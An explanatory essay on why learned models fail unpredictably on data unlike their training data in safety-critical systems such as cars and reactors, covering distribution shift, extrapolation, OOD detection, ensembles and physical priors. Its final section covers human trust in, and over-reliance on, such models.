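# Learned models on unfamiliar data in safety-critical systems, and physical knowledge as a remedy

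## What counts as data unlike the training data, and what is a physical prior?

A machine learning model is a program that makes predictions using a rule fitted to examples, rather than one written by a programmer. Engineers use such models to spot pedestrians in camera images, fly drones and forecast when machinery will wear out. The models often do well in conditions like those of their examples, but they can fail badly and without warning in other conditions. In a car, an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, such a failure can kill people. Some researchers propose building known physics into the models so that it, along with the examples, limits what they can predict.

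### Fitting a model and testing it

Fitting works in the same way for tiny models and huge ones. The designer picks a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters, and a loss function, which measures how far the formula's outputs lie from the right answers. A training algorithm then changes the parameters to shrink the average loss over the examples. For n examples, each an input x with its correct output y, that average is

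(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where f is the model and L the loss function. A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent systems, may have billions of parameters. A straight line has two, its slope and its height, and two are enough to show the trouble.

The AA's *Stopping Distances*, a guide from a British motoring organisation, lists the distances that learner drivers memorise: 40 feet at 20 mph, 75 at 30, 120 at 40, and so on up to 315 at 70. They all follow the formula v + v²/20, where v is the speed in miles per hour. Suppose an engineer treats these figures as measurements, has only the three for the slowest speeds, and fits a line to them by least squares, with squared error as the loss. The best line is 4v − 41.7, which is within four feet of each of the three points.

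The engineer checks the line as machine learning researchers would, by keeping some examples out of the fitting and measuring the error on them afterwards. On held-out drives at 25 and 35 mph, the error is about two feet, which looks excellent. But at 70 mph the line predicts a distance 77 feet too short, and at 10 mph it predicts a stopping distance below zero.

The held-out test did not reveal this because its drives came from the same source as the training drives. Such tests assume that training examples and later cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, as Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. If that assumption holds, the average loss on enough examples is close to the average loss in use. If it fails, there is no such guarantee, and a larger held-out set from the same source only gives a more precise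 estimate of the wrong quantity.

The training distribution is the range and mix of conditions represented in a model's training data. The mix matters as well as the range. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, describes a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed in one that serves mostly veterans or rural patients. The original data may well have included some patients like these. But training lowers the overall error partly by accepting more mistakes on rare cases, so the error rate rises when those cases become common.

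### Inside and outside the data

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would rarely or never produce it. The older terms interpolation and extrapolation refer to predictions inside and outside the region that the training data enclose. For the line above, a prediction at 35 mph is interpolation and one at 70 mph is extrapolation.

With a single input, "enclose" just means lying between the smallest and largest value. With several inputs the usual device is the convex hull. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, define it as the smallest convex set that contains every training point. A point x lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points:

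x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, with every α at least zero and all of them summing to one.

In two dimensions, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. The convex hull test checks whether a new point falls inside the band.

The test can count a region as inside the hull even when it contains no training data. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with training points arranged on a circle, where the hull includes the empty middle. Similarly, a test fleet might record town driving at 20 mph in dry weather and in heavy rain, but motorway driving at 70 mph only on dry days. On a chart of speed against rainfall, those records span a triangle. A drive at 40 mph in moderate rain falls inside it, although the fleet never recorded anything similar.

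With many input variables, the hull test makes the opposite error and rejects nearly everything. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) shows that above roughly 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of the existing ones unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. A camera image has a dimension for every pixel, far more than 100. By the hull definition, an image classifier therefore extrapolates on practically every new photograph, including held-out photographs from its own training source, on which classifiers do well. Extrapolation in this sense doesn't imply that an input is OOD, and it predicts failure poorly.

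Schultz and colleagues prefer to estimate how dense the training data are near a new point. Their method, kernel density estimation, places a small bump over each training point and adds the bumps together. The sum is high where training points are close together and near zero in gaps, such as the middle of the circle. They tested the method on four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset, with several types of model. Prediction errors were generally larger where density was low, and the models' estimates of their own uncertainty were less reliable there. This evidence is useful, but it comes from tables of material properties, not from cars or reactors.

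Schultz and colleagues state that a model's domain has no unique definition, and they set their cutoffs by how much error a user will accept. Grasselli and colleagues add that density scores depend on which features describe the data, and that the link between score and error varies with the system and the model. Being out of distribution is therefore a matter of degree, and someone has to choose any sharp cutoff between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

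### New inputs, or a new law

Conditions can differ from the training data in two ways. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the law connecting input to output stays the same. When a driver who has only driven in town joins a dry motorway, the speeds are new but the physics of braking is the same. In a concept shift, the law itself changes, so the same input leads to a different output. Ice is an everyday example. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, the official British guidance, warns that stopping distances on ice or snow can be ten times greater than on dry roads. A car at 30 mph may need 750 feet to stop instead of 75.

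In the notation of Tamang and colleagues, covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of inputs, but not P(Y|X), the distribution of outputs for a given input. Concept shift, which they also call semantic shift, changes P(Y|X). More data can often fix a covariate shift because the old examples remain true, but after a concept shift the old examples are misleading. A detector that checks only speed would not flag 30 mph on ice, because 30 mph is in the middle of the training data.

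Whether an engineer faces new inputs or a changed law depends partly on what the model measures, because an apparent change in the law is often due to a missing input. If the braking model also measures the grip of the road, ice becomes a new input under an unchanged law. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect at traffic lights. A learned controller that measures only the length of each queue may receive identical inputs on two days, yet the traffic may develop quite differently over the next few minutes, perhaps because of an accident the controller cannot detect.

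*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that where the new inputs do not overlap the old ones, the standard measure of change in the law relating inputs to outputs is ill-defined and impossible to estimate. The paper offers a better-behaved substitute, but a designer with no data from the new region still cannot tell from the data whether the same law holds there. For example, drives at 20 to 40 mph contain no information about whether the law they follow also holds at 70 mph, so any confidence that it does has to come from outside the data.

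### Safety-critical systems and their limits

A system is safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. The National Academies committee names nuclear reactors, cars and aircraft as typical examples. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and engineers call a system safe once its risk falls below a level that society accepts. That level is very low in commercial jet aviation, with a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022.

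Safety engineers reach such figures by listing the hazards, specifying what each component must do, testing each component against its specification, and defining the conditions under which the safety argument holds. For an automated system, these conditions are called the operational design domain, and they are the ones engineers design the system for and the rules allow it to operate in. A self-driving system's domain might be freeways in daytime and good weather. The system should refuse to drive outside its domain.

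The operational design domain and the training distribution are easy to confuse, and much of the danger comes from the differences between them. The domain is a written description, while the training distribution is whatever the data happened to contain. A car on a freeway at noon under a clear sky can be entirely within its domain and still meet a kind of vehicle that appears nowhere in its training data. Detecting the edge of the domain can also fail. If the car uses a learned vision system to detect fog, that system's errors can lead to wrong decisions about whether the car should be driving at all.

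Learned components fit badly into this way of working. The National Academies committee's most important finding was that the machine learning and safety engineering communities have different methods, standards and cultures, which they must reconcile. A conventional component has a written specification, while a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the hope that the right answer for an input between two known cases also lies between their answers. Machine learning researchers like general-purpose models that work in many environments, and they tend to leave the range of those environments implicit, whereas a safety engineer has to state it first. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning outright.

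On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a 5 percent error rate counts as excellent, while safety practice calls for failure rates below one in a billion in critical subsystems. The committee judged that gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The two rates are not quite comparable, because a misread photograph does not necessarily lead to a crash. A vehicle can slow down, look again or consult another sensor, and the committee recommends designs of this sort. The committee's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that engineers cannot verify before deployment that the training data vary in all the ways that matter, and checks for unfamiliar inputs are valid only if they do. Engineers would be unable to list the unfamiliar inputs in advance for any model that learns only from examples, however it is built.

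### Physical priors

A physical prior is knowledge of the physical system that designers put into a model instead of leaving the model to learn it from data. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of methods for predicting equipment failure, adopts three conditions from earlier work: the knowledge comes from a source independent of the data, it has a formal representation, and designers integrate it explicitly. A network that has learned from thousands of recorded drives that faster cars need more room has no physical prior, even if it behaves as if it had one.

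Three examples show the range:

- Energy is conserved. A model of a swinging pendulum with nothing pushing it may not predict that the pendulum will rise higher than its starting point.
- More speed means a longer stop. This fixes only the direction of an effect and leaves its size open.
- A hot object cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature T and that of its surroundings, Tₛ. As an equation, dT/dt = −k(T − Tₛ), where k depends on the object and on what surrounds it.

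Hao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, rank priors from strong to weak, with differential equations such as the cooling law at the strong end and common-sense physics at the weak end. The stopping distances show why strength matters. The engineer's straight line already obeys the weak prior that more speed means a longer stop, but it was still 77 feet short at 70 mph. Mechanics gives a stronger prior. The distance a car covers while the driver reacts is proportional to its speed v, and the braking distance is s = v²/(2μg), where μ is the grip between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the engineer fits a × speed + b × speed² to the same three low-speed points, the prediction at 70 mph is exactly the official 315 feet. The match is exact only because the official distances follow a formula of this form, and real measurements would scatter.

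The proposed remedy for failures on unfamiliar data is to build physical knowledge into learned models, so that physics restricts their predictions where training examples are missing. This remedy depends on the physics still holding there.

Researchers who favour physical priors are cautious about whether they improve generalization. Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, a survey of several hundred papers, that priors can "potentially" do so. They warn of a trade-off, because a stronger prior leaves the model less room to represent behaviour that departs from the assumed laws. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats the conditions under which physical knowledge helps as a question for research.

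Even the braking formula runs into this difficulty. *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong*, an article in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, puts μ at about 0.68 on dry tarmac and as low as 0.4 on a wet road. The equation still holds in the rain, but the engineer's b came from dry roads and so reflects dry grip. At 70 mph in the wet, the model would still predict 315 feet, while the Highway Code tells drivers to allow at least double that.

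## Why do learned models become unpredictable outside their training data?

The braking model that failed in the rain had the right equation but one wrong number, the grip of the road. Most learned models are not based on such an equation, and their training data leave far more than one number undetermined. Their predictions in new conditions therefore depend on chance differences in training, the type of model, and patterns that happened to hold in the training data.

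### Many models fit the same data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Which model it returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the network's random starting weights. The choice hardly matters on inputs like the training data, but it can matter a great deal on other inputs.

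The simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person at first passes the disease to β others per day and stays infectious for D days. Early in the outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate this difference from the early case counts, but not β and D separately. Suppose the rate is 0.2 a day. An illness that lasts ten days with β = 0.3 fits the counts, and so does one that lasts a single day with β = 1.2. But the model predicts that about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5 percent in the second.

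D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from the same equations they fitted, so the form of the model was exactly right. Even so, fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which fit they got depended on the starting guess for D, how long a patient stays infectious. Epidemiologists address this by using information from outside the case counts, such as measurements of how long patients carry a virus. Engineers do the same when they supply a braking model with the grip of the road.

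The effect also appears in large neural networks. The same researchers trained one image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test, the 50 networks averaged 75.9 percent correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread shows that training had not settled how the networks would behave on such pictures. A network's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated one. A larger network, first trained on 300 million other images, did much better on both tests, but its scores still varied far more on the pixelated test than on the ordinary one.

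The same thing happened with a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease. Ten versions differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, yet their scores varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on images from familiar cameras. Two of the versions had nearly identical error patterns on the four familiar cameras and clearly different ones on the fifth. Only 287 images came from the new camera, which adds noise, but a statistical test suggested that noise alone did not explain the difference. Ordinary test results would not have helped a hospital choose between those two versions.

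### The type of model decides how the curve continues

Some of a model's behavior outside its training data is predictable because it follows from how the model is built. Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network can only produce a function made of straight pieces joined at kinks. Far enough from the data there are no more kinks, and the function continues in a straight line.

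Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out how soon this happens. Take any direction u from the origin and move a distance t along it. For a very wide two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error, they proved that

f(tu + hu) − f(tu) → β·h as t grows

where h is a further step in the same direction and β is a constant slope that depends on the training data and the direction. The gap between the network's slope and β shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In practice the straight line begins almost at once. The researchers trained networks of various depths and widths in more than 2,000 combinations of settings and followed each along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of its data. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly straight line, over 96 percent of the results were above 0.99.

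Learned models can underestimate braking distance at speeds above those in their training data. On a dry road with good grip (μ = 0.8), and with g = 9.8 m/s², the braking distance v²/(2μg) is v²/15.68. Suppose a network learns this curve perfectly from drives at up to 25 m/s (56 mph), then continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at that speed, about 3.19 metres for each extra metre per second. A decision tree, another common type of model, splits the range of speeds into intervals and predicts one fixed value in each. Its last interval has no upper end, so its prediction there stays the same however fast the car goes.

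| Speed | True braking distance | Straight-line continuation | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 39.9 m | 39.9 m | 39.9 m |
| 30 m/s | 57.4 m | 55.8 m | 39.9 m |
| 35 m/s | 78.1 m | 71.7 m | 39.9 m |
| 45 m/s | 129.1 m | 103.6 m | 39.9 m |

At 35 m/s the straight line predicts a braking distance of 71.7 metres, which is 6.4 metres too short. A car that starts braking that far from an obstacle is still doing 10 m/s, or 22 mph, when it gets there. If it started braking at the distance the tree predicts, it would hit the obstacle at about 55 mph. The straight line's shortfall grows with the square of how far the speed is beyond the data, so going from 10 to 20 m/s beyond the data quadruples it to 25.5 metres. The example also assumes that the grip is known exactly, which it seldom is on a real road.

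Even 71.7 metres is favourable, because a real network only approximates the curve. If its last straight piece ran from 20 to 25 m/s and met the curve at both ends, the network would never be more than 0.4 metres out on that stretch, but it would predict 68.6 metres at 35 m/s. The two networks would perform almost identically on held-out drives below 25 m/s.

Xu and colleagues also tested when extrapolation works. ReLU networks extrapolated straight-line relationships correctly when the training data covered every direction from the origin, but they failed on squares, cosines and square roots. A two-layer network with units that square their input, instead of ReLUs, extrapolated a quadratic function well. A four-layer version did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers. So a network can extrapolate when its built-in form matches the real relationship, but the designer has to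 know that form in advance because it can't be determined from data inside the training range.

### Patterns that stop holding

A model can also learn a pattern that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink markings. Doctors had drawn these around lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer in the training photographs. It would predict nothing in a clinic that used the network before a doctor had marked the skin.

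This failure differs from underspecification because the training data favour one answer, and that answer is wrong. A network that ignored the ink would score worse on held-out photographs from the same source, since the markings reflect some of the doctors' knowledge. Retraining the network with another random seed or on more photographs of the same kind would not help. The designer has to remove the ink or collect data in which it is not correlated with the disease.

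Training data can also fit more than one rule. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so the images don't determine whether the label "camel" refers to the animal or the sand. In their geometric terms, the data lack some directions, and a network may extrapolate wrongly in those directions even when the true relationship is linear.

The National Academies committee lists similar losses in working systems. Models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines. A racing-drone controller trained by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but the human champions won easily after a small change to the track. According to the committee, experience on the old track did not carry over to the new one.

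### Predictions fed back as inputs

In the cases so far, something in the world changed. But a model that forecasts step by step can move outside its training data even without such a change, because it uses each prediction as its next input. Engineers forecast flows, temperatures and chemical reactions this way, with a network that maps a system's current state to its state a moment later.

Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies any error already present by a factor L. After n steps the total error can reach

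ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

If L is 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10ε. Cooling is an example, since two objects that start at slightly different temperatures end up at the same one. If L is 1.1, the total error can reach about 16ε after 10 steps and over 1,100ε after 50.

The sum still underestimates a learned model's error, because ε is measured on true states of the system, like those in the training data. After some steps, the model's input is a slightly wrong state, perhaps one that the real system could never be in, and the model's single-step error on such inputs can be much larger than ε. That larger error moves the next input further from the true states. Single-step tests on held-out data don't detect this, because their inputs are all true states.

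Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, describe this drift as a major obstacle to long forecasts. They trained networks to predict how two substances react and spread from random starting patterns, then tested them on regular geometric shapes. The errors of two networks that learned from data alone grew by orders of magnitude on the new shapes. These networks were also less suited to long forecasts than one that used the governing equations.

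### Confidence far from the data

These errors are more dangerous because a classifier's confidence, as most commonly measured, often rises as inputs move away from the training data. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores to probabilities. With two classes whose scores differ by s, the probability of the favoured class is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Far from the data, a ReLU network's scores change linearly as the input moves further away in a fixed direction, so the gap between them usually keeps widening. If the gap starts at zero and widens by 0.5 per unit of distance, the classifier's confidence is 62 percent at distance 1, 99.3 percent at distance 10 and 99.995 percent at distance 20.

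*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that ReLU networks almost always make high-confidence predictions far from their training data. However, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence on images cannot rise without limit, because pixel values have a maximum and so no image can be infinitely far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra output class and proves that it outweighs the original classes far from the data.

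That fix works for inputs far from the training data, but many dangerous inputs are much closer to it, such as an unfamiliar object photographed on an ordinary street by an ordinary camera.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector gives each input a score, and the system treats the input as unfamiliar if the score crosses a threshold. Most detectors take the score from a classifier trained for another task, using either the classifier's uncertainty about the label or the distance between its internal features for the input and those for the training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither quantity measures whether the input comes from a different source, and that adjusting the score will not change this.

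Their tests on images support the argument. They took 14 networks trained on ImageNet and set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar pictures passed. With uncertainty-based scores, an average of over 60 percent of unfamiliar pictures also passed. The opposite error occurred too, as the networks were highly uncertain about familiar ImageNet pictures that show several objects, which makes the right label doubtful.

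Distance between features failed for a different reason. A network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart did not need features that separate cats from dogs. When it was shown dogs, a distance-based detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Larger networks have richer features, but detection improves only slowly with size. Even for the largest network tested, which was pre-trained on images from across the internet, a classifier still had an error of more than 5 percent after seeing labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage a real detector lacks.

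Designers can also train a network to be uncertain on a collection of odd images. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of unfamiliar images on most of their benchmarks but cut the network's accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than 10 percent. The two aims conflict because a good classifier should give the same answer in fog as in sunshine, whereas a detector that relies on the classifier's output can recognize the fog only if that output changes.

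Li and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs can't be reliably detected just by flagging those with low probability under the training distribution. A detector also needs the input's probability under the unfamiliar source, which is unknown. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the unfamiliar data follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the training data then ranks −3 as more suspicious than 2, although the unfamiliar source almost never produces −3. In their experiments, better models of the training data were sometimes worse detectors. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites cases where deep generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, rated unfamiliar datasets as more likely than the data they learned from. The methods that work well on very strange inputs also tend to differ from those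 that work on slightly strange ones.

The objection matters less when the aim is safety. A reading of −3 is suspect whatever produced it, because the model was trained on hardly any examples near that value. The density scores of Schultz and colleagues worked this way on tables of material properties, but photographs are much harder.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in several general settings no method can be guaranteed to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. Informally, a detector must accept nearly everything the training distribution produces, and if unfamiliar inputs can come from anywhere, some source will produce them inside the accepted region. They add that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) lets the number of examples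 needed depend on the source of the unfamiliar inputs, and under this weaker requirement several of the negative results become positive. The theorems therefore rule out a detector guaranteed to work on all unfamiliar inputs, but one designed for a known kind may still be possible.

### When several models agree and are wrong

When training could have produced many different models, one remedy is to train several and compare them. In a deep ensemble, engineers train the same network from several random starts and use the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls ensembles the de facto gold standard, though their lead narrows once each network's confidence is well adjusted. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) finds that independently trained networks give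 matching results for valid requests and diverge on requests outside the training data. But running every network each time is too slow for real-time use, according to the paper. Pairs of the 50 image classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues similarly disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary test photographs and on 51 percent of a collection with unusual settings and viewpoints.

A crash study gave a much worse result. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten networks to imitate a slow simulation of a steel bumper hitting a barrier, using the thicknesses of two steel parts as inputs. The study measured how often the simulated movement of one point on the bumper fell inside the ensemble's uncertainty band. A well-adjusted band would contain it about 95 percent of the time. This one contained it 42.2 percent of the time on average over five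 test crashes, and only 5 percent of the time in the worst crash, where the band was 2.4 mm wide. Nine of the ten networks had settled on almost the same wrong answer.

The thicknesses in that worst crash were well inside the training range, so the ensemble's band could mislead even on familiar data. Another method used a single network, switched off random parts of it on each run, and measured how much the output varied. Its bands contained the true movement every time, but its average error was 4.5 percent, against 2.9 percent for the ensemble. Five crashes, measured at one point on one bumper, are too few to rank the two methods, but they do show that the networks in an ensemble can agree closely and still share an error.

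*Position* (2025) reproduces the problem on artificial data where the right answer is known. Standard settings that keep a network's function smooth pulled every member of an ensemble away from the right answer in one region, but the ensemble's estimate of its model uncertainty stayed low there. The paper predicts the same problem for dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, because it also smooths the function.

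In the braking example, ten networks that all continue in a straight line beyond 25 m/s will predict nearly the same distance at 35 m/s, and all ten predictions will be too short. The spread between them reflects differences in their random starting parameters, but not errors that come from the type of model or from a misleading pattern that every network has learned. Training on a million more drives below 25 m/s would bring the predictions even closer together without reducing the 6.4-metre shortfall. Li and colleagues observed something similar in a small classifier that uses a range of plausible parameters instead of one set. As they added familiar training data, the range narrowed and the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

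In principle, the solution is to consider more of the models that explain the training data. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) describes good calibration as counting how many of these models predict the wrong class. An ensemble of five or ten models is a tiny sample, and storing more than a few copies of a network with billions of parameters is unrealistic.

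In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA compared the main methods for estimating uncertainty on larger problems. They trained networks to predict air flow over cars using only fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and then tested them on notchbacks and estates. A plain network's error in predicted drag was 4.4 percent on new fastbacks and about the same on notchbacks, at 4.0 percent, but it was more than twice as high on estates, at 9.7 percent. A method that measures distance from the training examples in the network's internal features placed its extra uncertainty around the changed rear of the car, most strongly on the estates.

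Tangsali and colleagues warn that an uncertainty estimate is not guaranteed to rise on unfamiliar data. It can have the right average size on familiar cars and still fail to rise on unfamiliar ones. A method that measures distance between the network's internal features will miss an unfamiliar shape if the network gives it the same features as a familiar one. They also found that the ranking of the methods changed with the dataset and with the question the methods were used to answer, so good results on one test do not guarantee good results on another.

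Some unfamiliar inputs can be detected without a learned detector. If a model takes speed as an input and its training drives never exceeded 25 m/s, a single line of ordinary code can flag a speed of 35 m/s. This kind of check works for a few measured quantities with known ranges, but not for a camera image or for ice that no sensor detects.

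## Why do users distrust such models, and does their distrust track the failures?

Simple checks on speed or temperature can flag some unfamiliar inputs. But for camera images and hidden conditions, people such as drivers, doctors and control-room operators often have to decide case by case whether to follow the model. Experiments suggest that they do this poorly. People lose confidence in a good model after watching it make ordinary mistakes, yet they often keep following a model after its advice has become poor.

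### Trust that matches the model

Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define misuse as relying on automation inappropriately and disuse as rejecting capabilities it has. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, point out that a driver who trusts automation too little keeps steering when the automation would drive more safely, while one who trusts it too much endangers everyone on the road.

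*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) applies the same idea to single pieces of advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Some arithmetic shows how much it is worth to tell them apart. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share p of cases. If the user follows a share a of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones, the user ends up right in

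p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

of all cases. Take two users who both follow 90 percent of the right answers. The careless one also follows 90 percent of the wrong answers, and the discerning one follows only 30 percent of them. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, as it might be in familiar conditions, the careless user scores 86 percent and the discerning one 89. If its accuracy drops to 60 percent in unfamiliar conditions, they score 58 and 82. A trial in familiar conditions would hardly separate them.

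Users need some sign of which answers are wrong, but the usual signs come from familiar conditions. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomized experiments and found that both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe can affect laypeople's trust. But stated accuracy usually comes from held-out data, and a driver's experience of a car comes mostly from ordinary trips. Neither gives much information about how the model will perform on the first icy morning. The model's own confidence is not a reliable guide either, because it often rises as inputs move away from the training data.

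Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for them to understand it fully. An unfamiliar input is such a situation, and users bring to it trust they formed in other situations.

### Distrust after ordinary mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In one, 361 people used application data to predict how well past business students had done. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the model's results on 15 practice cases, their own results, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten new students.

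People stood to earn $1.78 on average by choosing the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. But those who had seen the model's results were significantly less likely to choose it. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

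The same thing happened when 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, although the human forecasts were off by about eight places on average and the model's by about four. Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of results saw the model forecast more accurately. Even so, those who had seen both were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform. In one smaller experiment, the difference could have been due to chance when the researchers counted only people who had seen the model do better.

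Unrealistic expectations seem to explain part of users' distrust. Before seeing any results, people in the airline experiment expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right. Disappointment doesn't explain all of it, though. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 55 percent of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not.

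This distrust did not track any failure on unfamiliar data. The model's average error on the student task was about 23 percentiles in the practice round and 22 in the paid round. People reacted to the ordinary errors of a model that still forecast better than they did. They also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and, on the student task, at detecting exceptions. It is reasonable to worry that a fixed model will miss exceptions in new conditions, but here that worry led people to choose the worse forecaster. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst and colleagues, 2016) offers a partial remedy by showing that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

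Trust in algorithms can start high and fall once errors become visible. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This is compatible with the results of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also had more confidence in the model's forecasts than in human ones if they had not seen the model perform.

### Do people notice when a case is unfamiliar?

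Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, studied this question by deliberately leaving part of the data out of training. In two of the tasks, simple models predicted whether a criminal defendant would break the terms of release before trial and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They trained these models on defendants aged about 25 and over, then tested them on younger ones as well. For a third task, guessing someone's profession from a short biography, they left the shortest biographies out of training.

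Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online in the United States. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Some saw the model's predictions as they worked, and others did not. The accuracies of people and models working alone, in percent, were:

| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
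| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

On the two defendant tasks, people agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases, and they agreed less often with its wrong predictions. Only part of this drop reflects well-placed distrust. On the first task, agreement also fell among participants who never saw the model's predictions, so people's own answers had moved away from the model's. Even on unfamiliar defendants, participants who saw the predictions agreed with wrong ones more often than those who decided alone. On the profession task, agreement was slightly higher on the unfamiliar biographies, perhaps because people had too little text to go on and relied on the model.

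Teams of people and models did not significantly outperform the model alone on unfamiliar cases in any task. One reason may be that recognizing an unfamiliar case helps only if the person can do better on it than the model, and the table shows that people mostly could not. If participants on the first task had known exactly which defendants were unfamiliar, and had relied on their own judgment for those and on the model for the rest, they would have scored about 62.2 percent with equal numbers of each, against 61.7 percent for always following the model. On the profession task, ignoring the model on unfamiliar cases would have lowered their score by about eight points.

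### Following a model that has gone wrong

Over-reliance is easier to see when an AI's good advice suddenly turns bad. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains records of 100 people solving 30 chess puzzles with AI advice. Players first chose a move, then saw the advice and made a final choice. For one group, 80 percent of the advice was good in the first 20 puzzles and 20 percent in the last 10.

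*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Shaoshan Liu, 2026) reanalysed these records. In that group, 69.6 percent of final moves were good just before the change. This fell to 20.8 percent in the next five puzzles and recovered to 32.8 percent in the last five. The moves players chose before seeing the advice did not worsen in the same way, so the advice was drawing them away from moves they could find alone. Of 48 players with a solid enough record for comparison, about four recovered to 90 percent of their earlier level by the end.

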